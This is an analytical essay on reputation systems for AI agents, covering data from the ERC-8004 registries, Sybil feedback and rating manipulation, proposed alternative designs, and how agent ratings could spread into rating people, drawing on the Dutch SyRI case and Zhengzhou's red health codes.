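Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent pays another agent to inspect photographs of a batch of components, and the report turns out to be good. The purchasing agent sends the Reputation Registry the inspector's number, a score such as 87, and up to two tags, such as "quality", to show what the score measures. The registry rejects the rating if it comes from the inspector's owner or operator. Anyone else may rate the inspector, including parties that have never dealt with it.

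The registry stores the score and tags and publishes them in a public log. The purchasing agent can optionally link to a file with more detail, such as proof of payment. The agent can later revoke the rating, but revoking it only marks the entry as revoked and doesn't delete it. Anyone may post a reply to the rating.

A week later, another buyer is considering the inspector. Its agent asks the registry for a summary and specifies which raters and tags to include. The registry returns the plain average of the matching scores, and the buyer decides for itself whether to hire the inspector. No agent has an official score, because De Rossi and colleagues expected specialised services to do the scoring outside the blockchain.

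Like China's national credit platform, ERC-8004 provides identities, records and a way to share them. It leaves ratings and consequences to its users, and doesn't penalise anyone for hiring an agent with bad ratings.

The first draft was stricter about who could give feedback. An agent that accepted a task had to authorise the client to rate it afterwards. This rule would have kept out ratings from strangers, but it would also have let a dishonest agent authorise only its friends.

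### What the registries contained in May 2026

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted*, collected every identity and reputation event on the three chains from launch to 13 May 2026. By then the three chains had 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records. They left out the Validation Registry because they found no live version of it.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
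|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file listing at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once theirs is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
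| Median cost of submitting one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were placeholders. Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 agents, or 7%, had a valid file that listed a service a client could use. On Ethereum, 1% of the owners' accounts held 58.5% of the agents. Some of this is legitimate, since platforms register identities in bulk for their customers. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 on to other accounts. Reserving an identity before using it is also legitimate. But the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are at work.

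Feedback almost never came with evidence of a transaction. On any chain, at most 0.6% of the records included proof of payment, and at most 1.2% referred to a specific task. A rating can be accurate without either. Many ratings on Ethereum concerned whether an agent's service was reachable, which a monitoring program can test without buying anything. So Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of dollar-backed token transfer that agents there commonly use to pay for services. Only 6.2% had, and the rest wrote 94.9% of the feedback. Some of the rest may have paid in other ways, but most were probably not customers.

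### One rating against 1,552

The scores are also hard to combine. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found 764 values above 100 and 20 below zero. Of those above 100, 730 were tagged "revenues", so those were amounts of money rather than ratings. Even ratings with the same tag weren't always comparable. On Ethereum, the tag "review" covered ratings out of 5 and out of 100, so a 4 could be very good or terrible.

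A plain average makes this worse, because a single extreme value can dominate it. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. The registry accepts values as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

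Capping every rating at 100 would stop this attack, but an attacker could still raise an agent's average more slowly by adding perfect ratings. An agent with ten ratings averaging 85 would need five more ratings of 100 to reach 90, and most agents have far fewer than ten ratings. Among scores that seemed to use a 0–100 scale, the median agent on each chain needed only one perfect rating to reach 90. On Base, that rating would cost $0.0027.

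Xiong and colleagues point out that the median agent on Base had received 259 times this amount in payments. But that median was only 70 cents, so very little money depended on these scores. The study did not examine whether manipulated ratings had caused anyone a loss.

The specification warns against averaging everyone's feedback and requires readers to name the raters they want to count. An absurd rating from an unknown account has no effect on a buyer who ignores unknown accounts. But the buyer then needs to know which raters are reliable, and the services meant to rate the raters did not yet exist.

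### Who wrote the feedback

The rule against rating your own agent applies only to accounts the registry has recorded as yours. An owner can open another account, put a few cents in it and praise the agent from there. Xiong and colleagues looked for such Sybil attacks by tracing each reviewer's account to whoever first funded it, since a new blockchain account needs some currency to pay its first fees. They flagged groups of reviewers whose accounts had a common source of funds.

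This flagged 45 of the 76 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain, and those 45 had written 96.3% of the feedback there. Some of the largest groups on the three chains rated long series of agents, giving them the same scores under the same tags. One account on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

A common source of funds doesn't prove common control. A company that paid its customers' first fees would produce the same pattern, and each customer might be honest. The flagged feedback also didn't always favor the agent. Where an agent also had other ratings, the flagged ones raised its score by a median of 11.0 points on Ethereum but lowered it by a median of 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. The percentages in the table are therefore better read as the share of suspicious reviewers than as a count of proven fraudsters. The repetition is harder to dismiss, and a buyer seeking independent opinions would have found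 very few on two of the three chains.

A median would be more robust than an average, since an attacker would have to supply about half of an agent's ratings to control the median. That protects a popular agent from one malicious client, but it does much less for an agent with three ratings when the attacker has a hundred accounts. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend several changes together, including fixed scales for tags, evidence of a real interaction, and a limit on influence per principal rather than per account.

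### Separate records for separate work

Even with better raters, a single score would not suit every job. One city's social credit score, for example, let residents offset family abuse by volunteering. Two proposals for AI agents try to avoid a single score.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, describes how agents could safely pass tasks to other agents and to people. It defines reputation as a public, verifiable history, and trust as a private threshold that each client sets for a given task. One option it describes is a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a specific kind of work. A client that needs a contract translated could search for agents with a legal translation credential from a body it respects, and ignore everything else.

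*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes "reputation cards", which keep a separate history for each type of work and record how rigorously each result was checked. Its example is a security audit of a financial program that holds $10 million. Agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, and ten security tasks that only automated scanners checked. Agent β has completed only 50 debugging tasks but 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate on the audits as judged by human experts. A single score would probably favour α. With reputation cards, the client looks only at the security cards and prefers β, and α would have to put up a larger deposit or start with less important audits.

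The two schemes differ in how they handle misconduct. Signed credentials work well for proving what an agent can do, but an agent has no reason to show a client a bad reference. A client that wants to know about failures needs a record the agent can't edit, such as a card, and somebody has to keep it. Tomašev and colleagues also use scores in their framework, where an agent whose reputation score falls suddenly would lose its access rights along the whole chain of delegated tasks. A credential system could therefore still rely on a general score for its most severe penalties.

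Keeping a separate card for each kind of work can turn an experienced agent into a beginner. Agent α has completed 510 tasks, but only ten count for the audit, and the more finely a system divides work, the more often this happens. Chishti and colleagues list the treatment of newcomers among their unsolved problems, along with collusion between agents and the verifiers who check their work. Separate cards also deter cheating less if an agent that cheats at debugging keeps a clean card for audits. Separate records are probably right for competence, but a client might reasonably want to know about fraud in any field.

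### The price of a new name

These records matter little to an agent that can abandon them. Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out the consequences of easily replaced identities in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. One of their examples is a woman who pretended to be ill in an online support group and moved to another group each time members found her out.

In their model, players meet at random and each either cooperates or cheats. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. In every round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players.

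With permanent names, everyone can cooperate, even with newcomers. The only players they need to cheat are those who broke the rules in the previous round. Breaking the rules gains a player 1 today. In the next round the offender has to accept −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2, if it is still in the game. If a share α of the players leaves each round, the probability of that is 1 − α. Cheating therefore brings no net gain as long as 2(1 − α) is at least 1, which means that no more than half of the players leave each round.

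This stops working when players can change names freely, because an offender can return as a newcomer and everyone cooperates with it. The remedy is for established players to cheat each newcomer for one round. The newcomer then gets −1 instead of 1, so an offender loses as much by changing names as it would by accepting the punishment. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". They prove that, in a large population where a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than this one. Honest newcomers are cheated too, which is the "social cost" in the title.

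Trusting strangers was beneficial in the donation game only because the strangers really were new. Where anyone can become a stranger at will, the other participants have to make doing so disadvantageous.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, add that a good reputation is a temptation as well as an asset, because clients entrust more money to an agent with a good name. Suppose clients pass a volume v through the agent each month. If it is honest, it keeps a fee f per dollar. If it cheats, it takes a share θ, forfeits a deposit of s per dollar and pays k to start again. Leaving aside the cost of good service and of tying up the deposit, cheating brings in more this month if

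(θ − f − s)v > k.

Suppose an agent earns a 5% fee on the money it handles, could steal half of that money, has no deposit and could restart under a new name for $100. If it handles $200 a month, it would lose $10 by cheating. If it handles $10,000 a month, it would gain $4,400, but it would then forgo $500 a month in fees until it found work again. Ignoring interest, losing its reputation would deter it only if rebuilding meant about nine months without work. If new agents can win clients in a few weeks, cheating would be more profitable than staying honest.

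A deposit of 45 cents per dollar would remove the gain, but honest agents would have to tie up that money too. Gatta and colleagues offer a theory without data on how agents behave, and the figures here are only illustrative. According to their model, designers need to raise the total cost of getting back to a good position, of which the registration fee may be a tiny part.

### Limiting the payment instead of trusting the score

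*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) assumes that false identities will always be easy to create, and tries to limit how much money they can receive. Its system keeps a map of which agents trust which others, and up to what amount, rather than a general score. A payment can go through only if a chain of trust connects the buyer to the seller and every link has enough unused capacity.

Suppose honest agents have only two links, each worth 10 units, to a fraudster's agents. The fraudster can create thousands more agents that vouch for one another up to 1,000 units each. Any payment from an honest agent to the fraudster's agents still has to cross one of the two links, so honest agents can have at most 20 units at risk at any moment.

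When a buyer pays 5 units through an intermediary, the system reserves 5 units on each link. Good feedback frees them and adds a direct link of 5 from the buyer to the seller. Bad feedback permanently removes them from both links, so the intermediary loses some of the buyer's trust for having vouched for a bad seller. This is the closest these designs come to Rönn's penalty for dealing with low scorers, though the loss can't exceed the payment.

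New sellers get their first link from a trusted starting agent by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity. An owner who opens a hundred fake shops with 10 units of credit each must therefore pay 1,000 units.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype with up to 10,000 false identities, and the amount at risk stayed at the original limit. Under two simpler policies, which counted positive reviews or added up the reported value of transactions, that amount grew in proportion to the number of identities. However, the protection also blocks many payments. On a map they built from real Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, 44% of the payments they tried were impossible because there wasn't enough trust between buyer and seller. Even with generous limits on the route, only half went through. In simulated markets that were denser, nearly all payments succeeded.

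The limit also applies only to losses at any one moment, not to total losses over time. A seller can earn more trust through small honest deals before a large dishonest one, and if a defrauded buyer misses the feedback deadline, the seller regains capacity. The guarantee also depends on the starting agents being honest.

### What should the record follow?

Even a permanent number may not identify what a buyer cares about. In the official discussion of *ERC-8004*, one AI developer objected that the language model behind an agent is not part of its identity. An owner could earn good ratings with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one under the same number. The number is also a transferable token, so the owner could sell it and its ratings to someone with worse intentions. Gatta and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent's protocol identity, which ERC-8004 provides, from its economic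 identity, meaning whoever bears the consequences.

If ratings attach to a number that can pass between models and owners, good behaviour may reward an operator without revealing which model to copy. This is a serious problem for the hope that reputation will favour cooperative kinds of AI. To select among AI systems, a registry would have to record the model version and, when the model changed, start a new history or at least mark the change.

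To deter misconduct, designers need to tie an agent's record to something that outlasts the software. One option is a deposit, which doesn't reveal who owns the agent. But it deters only misconduct that would gain less than the deposit, and it shuts out people who can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick raise the same objection to entry fees. They suggest giving each person a single certificate for each field of activity, without revealing who the person is. The remaining option is a verified principal. If the registry knows which person or company is behind an agent, they can't escape its record by getting a new number, just as the owner of a merchant listed on MATCH can't escape the listing by starting a new company. This is probably the most effective option for large sums, but the record then follows a person or a company as well as a piece of software.

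Premise 1 is therefore too strong. Agents that deal with strangers need a lasting identity or money at risk, and sometimes money is enough. ERC-8183, a related proposal from February 2026, would hold a client's payment until an evaluator accepted the work, so an agent with no history could still get a small job. These arrangements protect a transaction but do little to show which agents are generally cooperative. Buyers need shared records and lasting identities to judge that. They don't need a penalty on everyone who deals with an outcast, and only AgentValve has anything like one.

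### How far any of this is from universal

| Design | Status | What a cheat loses by starting again |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 identities and feedback | Live since early 2026 | Its ratings |
| ERC-8004 validation | No live version found by May 2026 | Its validation record |
| AgentValve | Prototype, tested on a local copy of Ethereum | Its entry fee and the trust it has earned |
| AgentReputation | Concept | Its cards and possibly a deposit |
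| Signed credentials for delegated tasks | Proposal | Its credentials |

Only the first of these is in use, and it is growing quickly. Zhang and colleagues report more than 550,000 agent identities registered on blockchains by October 2026, though they describe the market as in its infancy. According to CryptoSlate, Ethereum's official account promised "portable reputation", which would let an agent take its record from one service to another.

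In practice, reputation records don't yet transfer well between blockchains. Xiong and colleagues compared agents registered on more than one chain and found no significant correlation between their scores. Services have begun to calculate their own ratings from the raw data. One of them, Helixa, gives agents on Base a score from 0 to 100, but the score affects only those who choose to consult it. Some developers want such ratings to remain optional. Another contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion objected to a single registry because it would force every agent to use the same method of finding others, and expected several registries with different ways of measuring reputation.

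No agent registry comes close to being a universal reputation infrastructure. Paperwork and office politics are the obstacle in China, but ERC-8004's records are already public and open to any industry. Those records lack reliable content and a rating that many buyers accept, so a trusted scoring service for agents could spread much faster than a new government database.

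## How ratings of agents could become ratings of people

The second premise of the cautionary argument is that the parts of a reputation system for AI agents can be used to rate people. The third is that people will come under pressure to widen the system's use. China's travel restrictions on company heads each concern a single debt, but the fear about AI agents is much broader. An employer, a landlord or a benefits office could come to treat someone differently because of how their AI agent behaved in another part of their life.

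### Function creep and planned extension

Whether a change from rating agents to rating people counts as function creep depends on how it happens. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines the term as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

The definition has two main conditions. The change must be transformative, meaning that the system now does a different kind of thing and not just more of the same. It must also be hard to notice, usually because it happens in steps that each look like a small continuation. Koops thinks this second condition separates creep from innovation. People object to creep partly because nobody acknowledged that the change was big and needed discussion.

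An essay from the AI Now Institute gives the example of a company that uses a system to control workers' access to its grounds, then starts using it to track attendance too. This is a planned extension if the company announces the new use and negotiates it with the staff, but function creep if a manager simply starts looking at the gate records before deciding on bonuses.

An agent registry could expand through a planned extension. For example, an operator that rates shopping agents might decide to cover travel bookings too, publish the new criteria, invite comments and keep the travel ratings separate. The registry could also expand without anyone planning it. Suppose the operator adds a field for each agent's principal to stop fake reviews. A year later it lets customers search by principal because they find this convenient, and then a tenant-screening company subscribes. Landlords now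 use the registry to assess applicants, though nobody decided that they should.

Koops's definition of function creep doesn't establish whether creep does more harm than a planned extension. A legislature could vote openly for a citizen score, which would be a planned extension. Anyone who thinks it wrong to rate people's general conduct has to object to such a score whether it is planned or develops through creep.

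### Four routes from agents to people

Ratings could spread from agents to people by at least four routes, which we can call pooling, inference, forwarding and exclusion.

Pooling means a registry gathers the records of all of a person's agents under her name. The usual motive is to stop Sybil attacks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends issuing at most one root credential per person and binding every agent to its principal so that other agents can disregard endorsements that all lead back to one person. This is a sensible defence, but anyone who can see which agents share a principal can also combine their records.

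Experian (2026), one of the largest consumer credit bureaus, announced Agent Trust on 30 April 2026, with Visa and the internet company Cloudflare among its collaborators. The service links a verified consumer, her device and her agent, so that a merchant can trace each transaction back to the person who started it. According to SecurityBrief UK's *Experian launches Agent Trust for AI-led commerce* (2026), it includes a registry that tracks agents' behaviour and other risk signals. Merchants have good reason to check that a real customer is behind an order, and linking an agent to a customer does not rate her. But Experian also keeps files on how people repay their debts, and it would be well placed to combine them with its records on agents if it wanted to and the law allowed it.

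Someone who deals with an agent can draw conclusions about the person behind it without a registry. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) found that agents systematically reflect differences in their owners' behaviour, and that the better an agent mirrors its owner, the more it may reveal about them. If a prospective tenant's agent haggles over every fee, the landlord may decide that the tenant will be difficult. Such conclusions may be right. An agent that lies on its principal's instructions, for example, does reveal something about the principal.

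Forwarding sends a rating to organisations that don't know how it was made. Chinese agencies, for example, act on the court's blacklist without seeing the case. A rating also becomes less reliable when its purpose changes. A shop that logs a dispute may take little care over the facts if the worst result is a small deposit. If an employer later uses the same entry to reject an applicant, the employer can't see that the shop's standard of proof was far too low for that decision.

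People who have no agent or no record can be excluded without having a rating to contest. The Paypers' *Experian adds Akamai to Agent Trust partner ecosystem* describes an arrangement that is meant to let only verified agents and users buy from the merchants concerned. A person can be a verified user without an agent, so the arrangement doesn't force anyone to have one, but it would exclude people who can't or won't verify who they are. A stricter merchant might deal only with agents that have a good history. Such a merchant would turn away most people who don't shop with AI tools, and only 31% of consumers have used these tools to shop and transact online, according to a survey cited in Experian's *Trust is the foundation of agentic commerce*.

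### One woman with three agents

Suppose a woman called Marta uses one agent for shopping, another to deal with the benefits office and a third to apply for jobs. Over a year, the shopping agent makes 50 purchases, and eight end in a dispute, five because the seller sent faulty goods and three because the agent ordered the wrong size. Nobody was dishonest, but the registry records only whether there was a dispute.

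The registry's rating is the percentage of dealings without a dispute, so the shopping agent gets 84%. The benefits agent has filed 12 monthly income statements and the job agent has sent 30 applications. None led to a dispute, so both agents have 100%.

Shops could ask for a deposit from any agent rated below 90%. The benefits office could pay a claim automatically if the claimant's agent is rated 95% or more, and otherwise have an official check it first. Employers' software could reject applicants whose agents are rated below 95%.

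If the three records are separate, the only effect of the disputes is that Marta has to pay a deposit when she shops. She can even replace the shopping agent with a new one that has a clean record. This is fair enough in her case, but it would also help someone who regularly claims refunds for goods that arrived in perfect condition. Shops therefore have good reason to link her agents to her.

Now suppose the registry links all three agents through her verified identity and gives her a single rating. Of her 92 dealings, 84 went smoothly, so her rating is 91%.

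| Who checks | Separate records | What happens | Linked records | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops | 84% | Marta pays a deposit | 91% | No deposit |
| Benefits office | 100% | Automatic payment | 91% | Payment waits for a check |
| Employers | 100% | Software keeps her application | 91% | Software drops her application |

Linking has given the shops, the benefits office and the employers worse information. The shops no longer ask her for a deposit, though her shopping record has not changed. The benefits office delays her payments, though all 12 of her statements were in order. The employers lose an applicant because of other people's faulty goods and her software's mistakes.

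The registry could avoid the misleading average by listing the three ratings separately under Marta's name, which would help the shops. But a cautious official who sees 84% next to 100% may not ignore the lower number. If the benefits office flags anyone with an agent rated below 90%, separate ratings won't help her there.

The error can also persist after it has been corrected at the source. Suppose the benefits office marks her file "needs checking", and the housing office copies the mark. A month later the sellers admit that the goods were faulty, and the registry deletes five disputes. Her overall rating rises to 97%, and the benefits office resumes automatic payments. The housing office saw only the mark and not the percentage, so it has no reason to change anything.

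Even without any links, an employer might reject Marta because her job agent writes as bluntly as she does. If she closes all three agents, an employer that considers only applicants with a record won't see her application.

The example supports premise 2. The only technical difference between the two halves of the table is a shared identity, which turns three records about software into a rating of a woman. But the harm also depended on the benefits office and the employers choosing to consult a rating based partly on shopping disputes and setting a threshold that she missed.

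### A welfare system run by agents

The most detailed account of how such ratings might arise without anyone planning them is in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), by Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov of Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin. Their account is a constructed scenario, so it contains no measurements of how real agents behave. They describe it as prospective, do not claim that events will unfold this way, and know of no welfare system that uses interacting agents yet.

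In this scenario, authorities use agents to check claims, pay benefits, request evidence and look for fraud. Each citizen also has an agent, which acts as a "digital twin" and claims whatever the law entitles the citizen to.

In an ordinary application, the citizen's agent submits his data and the authority's agent estimates the risk of fraud. The law forbids the use of characteristics such as ethnicity and religion, but the agent's model can use facts that correlate with them, such as postcode, education or spending habits. A member of a disadvantaged group may therefore get a high risk score even though no one meant to discriminate.

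The tax authority or the employment service then receives the score as the words "high risk", without the data or the model behind it, and records it as a fact about the citizen, like his age.

Next, the agents often begin to reach the same conclusions because they use similar data and scoring methods. Each treats the others' agreement as confirmation, like a bank that counts one unpaid tax bill three times because it affects three ratings. Suppose three models each wrongly flag 10% of 100,000 honest claimants. All three would flag only about 100 of the same people if their errors were independent, but 10,000 if the second and third models repeated the first.

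People still supervise the agents, but heavy workloads encourage them to trust the results. Citizens' agents also learn to phrase requests strategically or withhold data, which can look suspicious. Darius and colleagues expect wealthier people to keep their agents separate from the rest of their data. People who depend on housing aid or subsidised school materials can't do this, because those programmes record what they do.

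Investigators then use the shared judgment to concentrate on people marked as high risk, while the others face less paperwork. If an agent withholds support from someone who needed it, the mistake looks like a success because the system counts the unspent money as a saving.

In the fifth stage, people marked as high risk face more requests for documents, longer delays and home inspections. Some stop applying. The authorities' systems may record this as a fall in need, and support budgets shrink.

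Finally, officials and citizens stop believing each other. Because the models agree and everyone has followed the procedure, officials conclude that the decisions are fair, but citizens see refusals that nobody can explain. Some citizens withdraw from the system or resist it, and their agents may do the same on their behalf.

The first two stages are the most plausible, because they need only a biased model and a shared database. The later stages also require budget officials to misread falling applications, and no court, journalist or parliament to intervene for a long time. The whole sequence is therefore much less likely than the first two stages, but a wrong label that spreads to the tax office would be harmful even if the later stages never happened.

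The scenario also starts differently from the fear about agent registries, because the authority's agent rates the citizen directly, from data about him. His own agent matters mostly later, when its tone and timing become further clues and it gains a reputation among the authorities' agents. The scenario therefore illustrates forwarding well and inference to some extent, but it provides little evidence about whether a shopping agent's ratings would reach a benefits office.

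### What SyRI did, and why a court stopped it

Darius and colleagues draw most heavily on a real case, the Dutch fraud detection system SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication). The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes the system and its history in detail.

One of SyRI's forerunners was Waterproof, launched in 2005. Officials used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. Water companies measure consumption to bill customers, so this use comes close to Koops's definition of function creep. After the data protection authority criticised the project, officials moved the work into a more closed environment called the "black box", which they used until 2010. An act in force from January 2014 gave SyRI its own legal basis. From then on it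 was a planned extension with public rules, but this did not make it lawful.

A SyRI project began when at least two public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to link their files. The rules allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, fines, housing, debts, education, pensions and benefits. The court said it was hard to think of any personal data that did not qualify.

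A foundation combined the files, replaced names with codes and compared the results with a risk model. Each indicator of possible fraud earned a person points, and unusual indicators earned more. The government gave the example of someone who rented several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registered several vehicles within a short time. If the total exceeded a fixed cut-off, the foundation decoded the person's identity and passed the data on. Analysts at the labour inspectorate then decided who deserved a risk report, which marked a person or company as worth investigating. Reports could stay in a register for up to two years, and the police and prosecutors could get them on request. The authorities had no duty to tell the person concerned.

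On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim, but the government had kept the model and its indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour. The court therefore couldn't verify how the system worked, and it didn't see how someone with a risk report could defend themselves. The law also didn't require an independent body to check beforehand whether a project needed so much data.

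The court found only a risk that SyRI would reproduce historical biases and put disadvantaged groups at a systematic disadvantage, whereas Darius and colleagues write that it did so. The government confirmed that the authorities had used SyRI only in "problem districts", which the court said was not necessarily disproportionate in itself. The court also assumed, based on the government's statements, that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, although the law allowed it.

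SyRI resembles the start of the Fraunhofer scenario more than the rest of it. An authority scored people in secret and gave the results to other authorities. But the law restricted who could receive a risk report and how long they could use it, and a report included the analysis behind it, not just the words "high risk". The judgment doesn't show that agencies copied one another's conclusions until those conclusions became permanent.

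The Hague District Court's ruling was also narrower than is often assumed. It did not hold that risk profiles are always unlawful, and it left in place a separate section of the act that lets public bodies exchange data. It did not order the government to publish the models or destroy all the data it had collected.

### Three objections

Some objections to rating people don't apply to agents. A developer can put an agent through the same thousand test purchases after every update, which nobody can do with a job applicant. If one copy of an agent cheats, a buyer has good reason to distrust the other copies, whereas it would be unfair to distrust a man because his brother cheats. When an owner retires a bad agent, nobody loses a livelihood. A registry could therefore treat agents more harshly than would be fair to people, and we could accept this without accepting the same treatment of people.

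This objection applies mainly to inference, because a buyer who can test an agent has less need to guess what its owner is like. It is only a partial answer. The findings of *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* suggest that two copies of the same software can behave differently for different owners, so tests of one are an imperfect guide to the other.

The same differences make pooling more likely. An owner who can retire an agent without regret can also abandon it after a fraud. Disposable identities weaken reputation, as Gatta and colleagues argue, so designers look for a person or company to hold responsible. This is the best support for premise 3 because it doesn't assume that anyone wants to rate people. Designers who want only to stop fraud could still build the shared identity that turned Marta's three records into one.

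Ratings of people also existed long before AI agents. Credit bureaus, the Chinese court's blacklist and SyRI did not depend on them. A government that wants to score its citizens already has their tax and benefit files, from which it can learn far more than from complaints about a shopping agent. The objection is strong against forwarding and exclusion, because a ban on agent registries would end neither problem. SyRI's reports could reach the police without any agents, and people who had never borrowed had trouble getting loans before software agents could shop for anyone.

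It works less well against pooling and inference, which would use information that is now scattered or doesn't exist. Most of Marta's disputes would once have stayed in the files of eight shops, and her job applications in the files of 30 employers. If agents handle all of these dealings and a registry records them in one format, combining the records becomes much easier. The long history of rating people also suggests that the combined records would find buyers.

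The remaining objection is that rating systems do not extend themselves. Bøge and Lauritsen's *Reassembling surveillance creep* contrasts the idea that surveillance technologies spread by their own logic with accounts in which creative users find new purposes for them. If users drive the spread, someone decides on each extension, and the law can forbid that decision. In Marta's case, the registry decided to link her agents and the benefits office decided to consult the result. The European Union's ban on social scoring is meant to block such decisions.

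Law is the best answer to pooling and forwarding, because both require an organisation to link or send data, and a court can identify which organisation did it. The SyRI case shows that legal action can succeed. But de Vries (2011), in *Hoe waarschijnlijk is function creep?*, thinks function creep is almost impossible to prevent, though democratic control and fixed procedures can limit its abuse. SyRI also gives him some support, since the ruling came six years after the act took effect and about fifteen years after officials began checking water bills.

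The opponents of SyRI at least had a published law to challenge. A landlord who rejects applicants because he dislikes how their agents behave, unlike SyRI, links no files, and he may never give his reason. If a thousand shops each decide to serve only agents with a good history, a person whose agent lacks one loses access to most of the market and would have to bring a thousand separate complaints.

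## Who sets the criteria and holds the records

If a thousand shops serve only agents with a good history, whoever keeps that history has power over every agent that wants to deal with them. The fourth premise of the cautionary argument is that a controller can use the system for its own purposes.

Control of a reputation system consists of four powers, and different bodies can hold them. Suppose a company runs a registry of purchasing agents and also sells its own purchasing agent.

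Because the company defines good conduct, it can openly favour its own product. It could count comparing prices on a rival marketplace as misconduct. Every rating would then follow the published rules, so a rival who complained could not point to an error. Meritown used its power to define good conduct when it penalised residents for legally petitioning the local government.

Whoever issues identities decides who can build up a record. The company could keep a rival's new agents waiting for months, or give its own agent a fresh identity after a scandal. It could also create spare identities to praise its own agent, which anyone can already do easily in ERC-8004's open registries.

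With the power to alter or withhold records, the company could delete a complaint, invent one, or hold back a rival's good feedback until a contract has gone to someone else. Withholding is especially hard to catch because a buyer that doesn't know a record exists won't notice that it's missing.

Whoever has the power to order exclusion can oblige others to refuse an agent. Without that power, a bad rating is only advice, and a buyer who has had good service from the agent can ignore it.

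### A pass mark of 70

Suppose agents need 70 points out of 100 to trade. Up to 60 points are for performance, such as paying on time and ordering the right goods. The other 40 are for obeying the controller's terms, which might include sending all payments through its own payment service.

| Agent | Performance | Obedience | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, refuses the terms | 60 | 0 | 60 | Can't trade |
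| Two thirds of full performance, obeys | 40 | 40 | 80 | Trades |
| Half of full performance, obeys | 30 | 40 | 70 | Trades |
| Perfect, obeys a quarter of the terms | 60 | 10 | 70 | Trades |

Buyers lose the best agent and keep one that does its job half as well. Developers who want customers will copy the agents that can trade, so nearly every agent on the market soon obeys. The system selects for obedience first, because no level of performance makes up for a refusal. Performance still matters a little, since buyers can choose the better agents among those that remain.

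An agent that performs perfectly but refuses the controller's terms scores 100 minus the points reserved for obedience. If the pass mark is 70, the agent can still trade when obedience is worth 30 points, but not when it is worth 31. The controller could also exclude the agent by raising the pass mark instead. Either change could look like a minor technical adjustment.

Some terms of this kind are reasonable. A registry may require agents to keep logs and allow audits, and an agent that refuses may have something to hide. One test is whether a counterparty would want to know about the refusal. A buyer has good reason to care about missing logs, but not about whose payment service an agent uses. Zhejiang's company scores did poorly on this test because politically connected firms earned extra points through official approval rather than better compliance.

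If the controller published the two parts of the score but set no pass mark, buyers could see the 60 for performance and still hire the perfect agent. The pass mark removes that choice, so Premise 4 is strongest when whoever writes the criteria can also order agents to be excluded.

### Red codes in Zhengzhou

A controller that can change the records can abuse a reputation system even if its criteria are unbiased. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, changed people's health codes to stop a protest. China had introduced these codes against Covid, and they were separate from the social credit system. According to Sixth Tone, the colour of the code on a person's phone determined their access to public places and services, and red was only for people with the virus and their close contacts.

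On 18 April, depositors at several small rural banks found that they couldn't withdraw their savings, according to Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*. Over the following months, hundreds of them travelled to Zhengzhou to demand answers from regulators. In mid-June, Chang and Luo (2022) reported in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* that several depositors' health codes had turned red when they scanned in at the city's main railway station. Patricia Thornton writes that the red codes kept them from leaving the station, and that some of the people affected were as far away as Shandong and Liaoning. According to Global Times, some local officials at first claimed to know nothing about the red codes.

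The city's discipline authorities opened an investigation on a Friday and published their findings the following Wednesday, 22 June. They counted 1,317 depositors with improper red codes. Only 446 had scanned a code in Zhengzhou, so about two thirds were not in the city. Two people made the decision. Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* identifies one as Feng Xianbin, a deputy secretary of the city's politics and law committee. The other was the secretary of the city's Youth League committee. Both held senior positions in the city's pandemic command, and they instructed three others to carry out the decision. The authorities punished all five. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* identifies four of them as officials.

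Five people with access to the records could restrict the movements of more than a thousand depositors without changing the criteria for a red code. Under the published rules, red still meant a risk of infection, so a review of those rules would have found nothing wrong. Stations and other public places already turned away people with red codes, so nobody had to order the railway to stop the depositors.

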